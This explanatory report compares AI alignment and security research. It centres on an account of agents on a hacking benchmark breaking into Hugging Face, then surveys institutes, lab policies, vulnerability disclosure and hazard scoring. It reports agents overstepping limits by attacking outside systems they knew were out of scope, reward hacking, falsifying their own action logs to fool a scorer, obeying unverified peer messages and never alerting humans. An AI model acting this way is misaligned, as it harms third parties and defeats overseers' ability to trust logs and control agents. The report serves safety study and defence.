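OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing, including the models' chains of thought, to find out why the agents had behaved this way. It identified four causes: reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The reward hacking began in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and earned a reward. Training strengthens behavior that earns reward, so the model became more likely to try something similar. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the attack.

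Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described how an agent might exploit a software flaw to raise its own reward. OpenAI's experience showed that a model can carry this habit from training to other people's computers. A security flaw in a training environment is therefore also an alignment problem, because rewarding an agent for exploiting it trains the model to hack. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still get through as tasks and models become more complex.

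Persistence made this worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks in the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and those that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the message board.

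Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some impossible tasks in some other way.

The unauthorised communication probably grew out of a useful skill. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and share results through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised their own channels during training, which reinforced this behaviour too. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply.

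The last cause resembles prompt injection without an attacker. Agents often treated messages on the board as instructions, although they could not be sure who had written them. One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An attacker who had found the message board could have given agents instructions in the same way. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to be more careful with messages from sources they cannot verify.

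### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI also let three outside researchers, working for METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

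According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them for cheating. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had instead reported that the models broke in to get test solutions, and early commentary, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, gave the same explanation.

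Wijk and colleagues supported this with an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 agents, and to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. These figures are rough because a model sorted the agents and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident, but acknowledged that most of the agents already had the correct flag.

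The difference matters for prevention. If agents are only looking for answers, a developer can keep the answers out of reach, but an agent trying to deceive the scorer has a reason to interfere with whatever checks its work. In this case the effort was pointless. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

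Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Some made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsified entries. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments. The agents' written reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely wrote about deceiving people.

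The two reports seem to conflict on whether this tampering worked. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had seen affected the logs that its graders or monitors rely on, yet Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The reports may describe different logs. Security staff need logs they can trust to reconstruct a break-in, and alignment researchers need them to tell what a model did.

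The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", meaning the program it was supposed to break into. Another admitted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and only three to six appear to have considered it.

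Employers rely partly on colleagues to report an insider who is breaking the rules. That safeguard failed among these agents, nearly all of which were copies of one model. Some agents also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others cheat. Reward hacking alone does not easily explain this, since an agent pursuing only its own score would have left the risk to others.

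OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information. There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned remedies, so their report is an independent check on the agents' behaviour but not on OpenAI's security.

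### Separate lessons, overlapping remedies

OpenAI drew separate lessons for security and alignment. On security, it advised organisations to assume that groups of agents can find unknown flaws, share them and combine them into an attack without human direction. It expects criminals and other attackers to use such groups deliberately. It therefore advised companies not to depend on any single barrier, and to keep testing their defences with their own AI agents. On alignment, it discussed how training had produced the behaviour and how the safeguards on its products might have reduced it.

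The remedies are harder to sort, and several depend on both fields:

| Remedy | Field it mainly draws on | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, with no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk tests | Security | The agents would have had far more trouble reaching Hugging Face, but no less reason to cheat |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests | Both | OpenAI estimates that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |
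| The instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products | Alignment | In preliminary tests, attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Both | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested |
| Training against cheating and against trusting unverified messages | Alignment | It might have weakened the motive, though OpenAI gives no estimate |
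| Clear rules for reporting misaligned behaviour and for stopping a test | Both | Staff might have stopped the tests in May or June |

OpenAI's estimates probably overstate how well the remedies work. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong when it tested them, and it had improved its monitoring using examples from the incident. New agents might fail in ways that the monitors do not detect.

An earlier warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alert reached the right people two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued. At the time, it could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Perhaps the most important change is therefore that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

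Better average behaviour alone would not have been enough. If product instructions had cut the number of agents attacking Hugging Face by a factor of 100, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and the method that first got into Hugging Face's servers came from a single agent. Hundreds of others could then copy it from a message board. This is the difference between average-case and worst-case reasoning that separates the two fields, but here the worst case came from a developer's own agents.

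Developers have to switch off some safeguards to learn what a model can do. OpenAI's product filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as dangerous, but a test that blocks hacking cannot measure how well a model hacks. The sandbox therefore has to be strongest when those safeguards are off.

### Warning shot or poor containment?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate without permission and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which the company attributed to both the incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

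Security leaders also saw the intrusion as an early example of attacks to come. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, after hundreds of chief information security officers had reviewed it. The post-mortem called the event "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack" and addressed its advice to companies that already use AI agents.

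The less dramatic reading is that OpenAI contained a dangerous test badly. It asked models to hack, switched off their safeguards, gave some of them a very long time to work, and connected them to a shared server that had internet access. Then it let the test continue after a security alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. She also noted that the company had not published the agents' exact prompt, which would help outsiders judge how far the instructions were to blame. Wijk and colleagues, however, report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw, so the agents can hardly have thought they had permission to attack Hugging Face.

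Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they kept going after writing that the attack was out of bounds. In a perfect sandbox, the same agents would still have been trying to deceive their scorer. But the case is weaker evidence about ordinary AI products, because the model that carried out most of the attack was experimental and trained for persistence, and its tasks may have had no solution. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the safeguards customers get.

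The intrusion is harder to blame on one company's mistakes because Anthropic disclosed four incidents from 2026 that also began in tests that Claude models escaped. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents had set up improvised message boards too. Two leading developers failed to keep models inside their tests, so the weakness probably lies at least partly in how the industry trains and tests agents.

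Both companies were also slow to notice. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it found out partly because Hugging Face had noticed and said so publicly. Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, went unrecognised for about seven months.

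## How have governments, laboratories and professional bodies joined or separated the two fields?

Governments used to fund the two fields separately, but Britain now employs people from both in one institute. The largest AI developers have joined the fields, at least in their written policies, which require better security as models become more dangerous. Professional bodies have done less to join them. Alignment researchers have very few shared ways of reporting flaws, which security practitioners have had for decades.

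### Two American research programmes

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop better defences against adversarial examples. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign and accelerates. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, built a shared testbed for measuring defences, a software toolbox, and a collection of images containing adversarial patches.

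Four years later, the National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of misalignment, among the failures that the research should prevent. Applicants could propose ways to inspect a model's internal logic for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, but not "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The NSF later announced $10.9 million in grants under the programme.

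This division works when a vandal alters a stop sign, but it is harder to apply when the system itself is searching for weaknesses. A researcher who wants to stop a model from exploiting the reward model used to train it would draw largely on methods from work on adversarial examples. But there is no outside attacker in this case, and it is unclear under the NSF's rule whether the model counts as an adversary. Agencies also used the labels inconsistently, since DARPA called the attacks it wanted to defend against an "acute safety challenge".

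The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separated the two in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk. As Qi and colleagues point out, the framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It refers readers to the practices of industries such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity guidance for security. The nuclear industry has also historically had separate treaties and rules for safety and security, and in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that its specialists in the two areas would benefit from working together more.

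### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change", but the government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse, and closer links with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

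Some early coverage suggested that the institute had dropped alignment too. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the possibility of AI running out of control. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) contradicted this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore these risks.

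The institute's later work supports Kyle on this point. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, lists six areas of risk. One is autonomous systems, where a team studies whether models can get around the controls on them and how likely they are to try. The agenda also covers the risks of widespread AI use to society and the use of AI to manipulate people, so the institute kept some of the social questions that critics thought it had abandoned.

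Several of the planned tests need both kinds of expertise. In one existing test, a model has to copy a set of weights out of a system while doing a legitimate task, without another model noticing. The institute also planned to test whether a model could insert weaknesses into a developer's code that would make its weights easier to steal, and whether it could steal the weights itself by attacking the developer's systems. The autonomous systems team expected to work on this last test with its cybersecurity colleagues. To map the ways control might fail, the team borrowed methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it.

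The institute also funds alignment research elsewhere. Its Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the project's advisers, including Buck Shlegeris, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who helped automate jailbreaks in 2023. Individual grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI. In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million for testing and research (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

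Critics of the new name wanted different things. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, accepted that there were serious security risks but worried about the harms the government had dropped. He told Fortune it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with them. Kyle answered that other parts of his department were working on bias, for example through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.

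Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that a security label could make weak scrutiny look strong. She noted that the renamed institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory just as AI companies were offering their models for military use. Such models can leak the sensitive data they were trained on, and she did not think this weakness could easily be patched. She therefore wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

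Ayesha Bhatti, the Center for Data Innovation's head of digital policy for the UK and EU, made nearly the opposite complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). She thought the UK government was still paying too much attention to a narrow set of risks and should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people use AI well.

Some security practitioners also had reservations about the change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against separating problems too rigidly. He worried that politicians would come to see AI safety as censorship, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He did not expect the new names to make much difference to regulation, which he considered largely ineffective already.

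### The American institute's two new names

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Most of its tasks concerned security, though its new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, help companies secure their systems, and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

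The task list does not mention misaligned models. The closest item is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by adversaries. Alignment researchers also look for covert behaviour, but they check American models as well and do not assume that somebody put it there on purpose. A rule limiting the centre to demonstrable risks could also exclude some of their work, because much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

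The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as continuing the institute's core mission. But Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a move away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and global competition.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability, so the order added to the existing confusion over terms.

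Money and staff probably matter more than the name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, though others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and funding.

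NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's late November request for public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users. The centre has therefore not stopped publishing altogether, but a guide to testing methods does not show how a particular model performed.

### Safety frameworks inside the laboratories

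AI developers began to write the link between the two fields into company policy in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it modelled loosely on the rules for biological laboratories, where more dangerous organisms require stronger containment. If tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, the policy required the company to protect the model's weights better and add safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own.

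These policies connect teams that might otherwise have little to do with each other. Suppose one team finds that a new model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The security team must then protect the model's weights against more capable thieves, and another team may have to improve the model's refusals and the monitoring of its users. If the security team is not ready, the company has a reason to delay the model even if its behaviour is excellent.

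| Developer | Policy and date of first version | How it links ability to security | Who was responsible, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Each safety level has its own security standard | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | A model rated "High" in a tracked category needs stronger security controls | An internal Safety Advisory Group advised, company leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw them |
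| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | From 2025, each critical ability has a recommended level on RAND's scale | Internal councils, including one on the safety of very advanced AI, reviewed the response |

In 2024, OpenAI created a board committee that covered both fields, the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter, a machine learning researcher, became its chair and reviewed decisions about models alongside members including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

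A joint committee near the top of a company does not guarantee cooperation lower down. OpenAI had one throughout the summer of 2026, when its responders traced a security alert to a test but did not stop the test. Companies also wrote the policies mainly to decide whether they could train or release a model. The policies are less useful to on-call staff who need to know whom to alert when an agent misbehaves during testing.

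Their triggers also cover misuse better than misalignment. Testers can measure how well a model performs on tasks involving weapons or hacking. They cannot measure as directly whether it would act against its developer, because a model may behave differently if it detects the test. Developers therefore often assess whether a model could do serious damage if it tried. Security practitioners take a similar approach to insiders, limiting what a systems administrator can do even when they have no proof that the administrator is dishonest.

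### Outside assessors with a desk

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began giving outsiders access similar to that of employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have such access. The company cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

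OpenAI followed in November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

All four come from alignment research or from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None is a conventional security company, though much of what they might need to check is security work. An assessor who finds that a model keeps looking for ways out of its sandbox also needs to know how good the sandbox is. The three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices could examine the agents but not the company's safeguards, and the new assessors could face the same limit if their scope is narrow.

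Anthropic compared its arrangement to having resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot replace them or end their visits, whereas AI developers choose their assessors. In September, before either announcement, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had objected that safety claims still depended on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had selected. It proposed a separate body to accredit and fund assessors.

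Security practitioners would find the arrangement less strange, because companies usually choose their own red teams too. But they also have a way for uninvited outsiders to report problems.

### Reporting a flaw

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker, and the two agree on a date to publish it, often about 90 days after the report. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE has run since 1999. Users can then look up the number, see which versions are affected and install the repair. Some companies also pay the finder a reward, known as a bug bounty.

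Security practitioners have extended parts of this system to AI. MITRE's ATLAS, which grew out of a 2020 project with Microsoft and other companies, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, with real cases. In 2023 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, listed the ten most important risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. The list also includes "excessive agency", or giving a model more power than its task requires. This entry covers harmful actions whatever caused the model to go wrong, so it applies to a misaligned model as well as a hijacked one.

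Companies took longer to extend bug bounties to the behaviour of models. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it paid up to $20,000 for flaws in its software but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model wrote. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. Jailbreaks suit a bounty because the finder can demonstrate them on demand and the company can check whether its fix worked.

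Alignment failures have no catalogue of similar standing. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of reward hacking examples in 2018, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds. When developers find worrying behaviour, they often describe it in their own reports, under headings they choose themselves. A particular kind of deception has no shared identification number that a customer could use to check whether a model has it, and no agreed scale for how serious it is.

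Part of the reason is that misbehaviour is harder to reproduce than a software flaw. A flaw usually belongs to a certain version and appears whenever someone follows the right steps, but a model may misbehave in one run out of a thousand. The developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour once, and at least as many again after retraining to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen. Retraining may also change the behaviour without removing its cause, so the developer cannot always announce a repair as a software company can.

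### Why one incident form does not suit both

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a common form for reporting incidents of harm from AI, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO have considered building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why security practitioners find the form inadequate.

The form was designed for harms of every kind, including those that involve no attack. In one case, a British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver. A useful report of that case describes the mistake, the person it harmed and the circumstances. In another case, someone used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. After an attack like this, a security team also needs to know how the attack worked, how easy it is to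 repeat, how many people know about it and which other products have the same weakness.

The additional information makes the report dangerous. Publishing the method helps potential victims protect themselves if criminals already know it, but could cause more attacks if hardly anyone does. Security practitioners therefore usually keep a little-known method secret until the maker has repaired the flaw. The person reporting the traffic camera has no such reason to wait. Requiring attack details for every incident doesn't help either, because an injury caused by a robot may not involve an attack, and the extra questions could bury the facts that matter.

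*When it comes to AI incidents* proposes either leaving security out of the common form or adding a security section that is used only when needed. It also recommends having a way to turn a safety report into a security report, since it may not be clear at first whether an attacker was involved.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that reports also need to go from security teams to alignment researchers. A reporting form with a question about whether any model had acted outside its instructions might have brought OpenAI's June alert to those researchers' attention.

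The post's distinction between accidental and intentional incidents is also hard to apply to that attack. No person meant to break into Hugging Face, but the agents did it on purpose. A complete report would need both the technical details that a security team wants and an account of what the agents were trying to do. It might also need to be published in two parts. Other developers could have been told immediately that the agents were trying to deceive their scorer, since that would have been of little use to criminals, but the previously unknown software flaws had to stay secret until somebody fixed them.

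### People who work across the fields

The evidence on how many people work across the two fields is mostly anecdotal. AISI reports that it hires specialists in machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. Soon after its name changed, it was recruiting for one team to counter misuse and two others, on control and alignment, to counter the loss of human control. The job advertisements do not show how often these teams work together.

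Joint events have become a way to recruit people into AI security. At an AI security forum in early 2025, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of RAND asked the audience to join what they called a very young field. In *The AI Security Landscape*, they illustrated how young it was with a Wikipedia search for "AI security", which suggested an article on airport security. They told people worried about alignment that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". This is a good argument for protecting model weights, though a well-protected laboratory can still train a misaligned model.

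They also listed problems for newcomers to work on. Laboratories did not know how much the higher security levels would cost or how much they would reduce productivity, and specialists disagreed about which hacking abilities in a model should trigger stronger safeguards. Both problems need people who understand how AI laboratories work and how attackers operate.

Careers advice has changed with demand. Mentors in the effective altruism movement used to meet security and IT staff who thought they had to retrain as machine learning researchers to be useful, and often told them to stay where they were. As interest in security grew, people began asking how to retrain as security specialists. At least one mentor advised against too many people doing so, because organisations also need engineers to build and maintain reliable systems.

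Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment researchers and security practitioners write papers together, or how many people have moved between the fields. The closest evidence is Sinha and colleagues' review of red teaming papers, which compared methods but did not count shared authors. A count would be difficult because the same person may publish in both fields. Nicholas Carlini, for example, is known for breaking defences and showing how to steal parts of a model, but he also co-wrote the 2026 follow-up to Greenblatt's post on upload limits, so a study could reasonably count him in either field.

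## What do the threat models and institutions of each community miss?

Security practitioners tend to miss harm that happens without an attack, especially harm to people who neither own nor use the system. Alignment researchers tend to miss ordinary criminals and the modest systems that most organisations run today. Both usually do not question what a system's owner wants, so they rarely address owners who use a system to do harm.

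Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to book outpatient appointments. The agent reads referral letters from family doctors, decides how urgent each case is, offers patients a time by text, and refills slots when someone cancels. It can read patients' records and change the calendar. Managers judge it by the share of slots left empty and the average wait.

### Harm without an attacker

The hospital's security team considers who might attack the agent and why. Criminals could sell the patient records, or shut down the booking system and demand a ransom. Someone could also hide an instruction to the agent in a referral letter, because these letters come from outside the hospital. The team therefore limits which records the agent can open, logs its actions and has a receptionist approve unusual changes.

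A clinic's scheduling agent learned from five years of booking records. Patients with insecure jobs or little English had missed more appointments than others, so the agent learned to double-book their slots. When both patients turn up, one of them waits two hours or goes home. Nobody has attacked the system. The agent used only records it was allowed to read, and the clinic has fewer empty slots, as the managers wanted. The harm began in training and falls on patients who never chose the agent. A security team working from a list of attackers and assets has no reason to look for it.

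Qi and colleagues observe that security work sometimes focuses more on protecting the particular system than on the harm that follows a failure. This has advantages, because a defence against hidden instructions can work much the same way in a hospital as in a bank. But the effects of double-booking are specific to the hospital, and only someone who knows how its clinics work would notice them.

### How hazard analysis works

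Safety engineers start with the harm. They call any condition that can lead to harm a hazard and rate its risk by the severity and likelihood of that harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf argues that threat modelling cannot replace this analysis. Threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, but the surroundings of a medical system, for example, include patients who need protection from it.

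Khlaaf's method begins with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. She borrows the idea from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The hospital might specify adult outpatient clinics and letters written in English. Khlaaf doubts that anyone can assess a general-purpose model for every use, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular designs rather than aircraft in general. The hospital therefore needs its own assessment even if the developer has tested the model thoroughly.

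Assessors then work through several categories, including the people involved, the parts of the system, and characteristics such as race, disability and language. They look for hazards in each combination. The list of people is broader than in most threat models because it includes those whose data trained the model, those it makes decisions about, and those who labelled the training data. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data did not represent darker skin properly. Another is the distress of data labellers who have to read hateful material about their own gender identity.

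For the hospital, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Hazard | What triggers it | Possible safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with little English get double-booked slots | Training on past attendance | The agent must not double-book any language group more often than others |
| An urgent referral goes into the routine queue | A letter that describes symptoms in unusual words | A nurse rereads every referral the agent marks as routine |
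| Patient records leave the hospital | An instruction hidden in a letter | The agent cannot send records to outside addresses |

Only the last row involves an attacker.

The assessors next rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Suppose tests show that the agent puts one urgent referral in 200 into the routine queue, where the delay could kill the patient. The severity is 1. Khlaaf defines "occasional" as between one in a thousand and one in ten, so the frequency is C and the hazard scores 1C. If the nurse catches 95% of these mistakes, one urgent referral in 4,000 still stays in the routine queue. The frequency is then "remote", and the score becomes 1D.

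A hospital with 400 urgent referrals a month would then misplace about one a year, down from two a month. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable. If it isn't, the assessors add another safeguard and recalculate the score.

Khlaaf admits that the frequencies are a weak point. Safety engineers can measure how often a mechanical part breaks, whereas the designers of a learned model determine how it learns but not what it learns. The hospital's figure of one in 200 comes from a set of test letters and may be wrong for next year's letters. It also wouldn't predict how often a failure happens when an attacker can trigger it on purpose, so a hazard analysis needs to include a threat model, as Khlaaf recommends. The analysis also covers only the hazards that the assessors think of, and an agent that searches for loopholes may find one they didn't list.

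### Scoring a deceptive model

Security teams usually know of more flaws than they have time to repair, so they rank them. The most widely used ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10, as Spain's national cybersecurity institute explains in INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets out the formulas for version 3.1, which was still the most used at the time. In the simplest case, the impact of a flaw is

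6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The assessor then adds a number for how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose the hospital's agent skips some urgent patients but reports that it has contacted them all. One assessor decides that nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything, and scores the deception at 0. A second counts the false report as high damage to integrity, which gives an impact of about 3.6. If the second assessor also assumes that the flaw is as easy to exploit as possible, that adds 3.9, for a total of 7.5, or "high".

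A third assessor agrees about integrity but notes that the deception required privileged access inside the hospital's systems. CVSS treats the need for such access as an obstacle to an attacker, so this assessor adds only 0.8, for a total of 4.4, or "medium". But the agent did not face this obstacle, because it had the access from its first day at work.

All three scores are defensible, because the formula has no input for whether a system tells its operators the truth. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* notes that organisations already interpret the criteria differently for ordinary flaws. It also applied CVSS and other established scores to 56 attacks on language models, and found that the results barely varied between attacks, which makes them little help to a team deciding what to fix first.

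The CVE catalogue of known security flaws has a similar limit. The chipmaker NVIDIA notes that an entry requires a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It thinks that individual models usually shouldn't get CVE numbers, and that the real vulnerabilities are in the software around them. That is reasonable when the problem is a program that loads a model unsafely, but not when it is a model that lies about its work.

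### New scores for agents

Several organisations have tried to adapt severity scores to AI. In 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a score for agents. It starts with a CVSS score for a software flaw and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten features, the new score is

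B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × 0.97,

where 0.97 is the default allowance for how close the flaw is to real attacks. Good safeguards can reduce the result by up to a third. The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw that can spread errors through a chain of agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4.

Deception is not among the ten features. If the hospital agent's features add up to 6 and it has no software flaw, the method has no starting score. An assessor who entered zero anyway would get 5.8, whether or not the agent was honest. The nearest feature is opacity, which covers how well people can trace the agent's decisions. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 because the agent gives false reports would add only about half a point.

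OWASP's list of risks is better than its formula in this respect. The list includes agents that delete logs or avoid creating them, and it names poor alignment as one cause of tool misuse. Its advice is also useful against a deceptive agent. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory instead of focusing on the software flaw.

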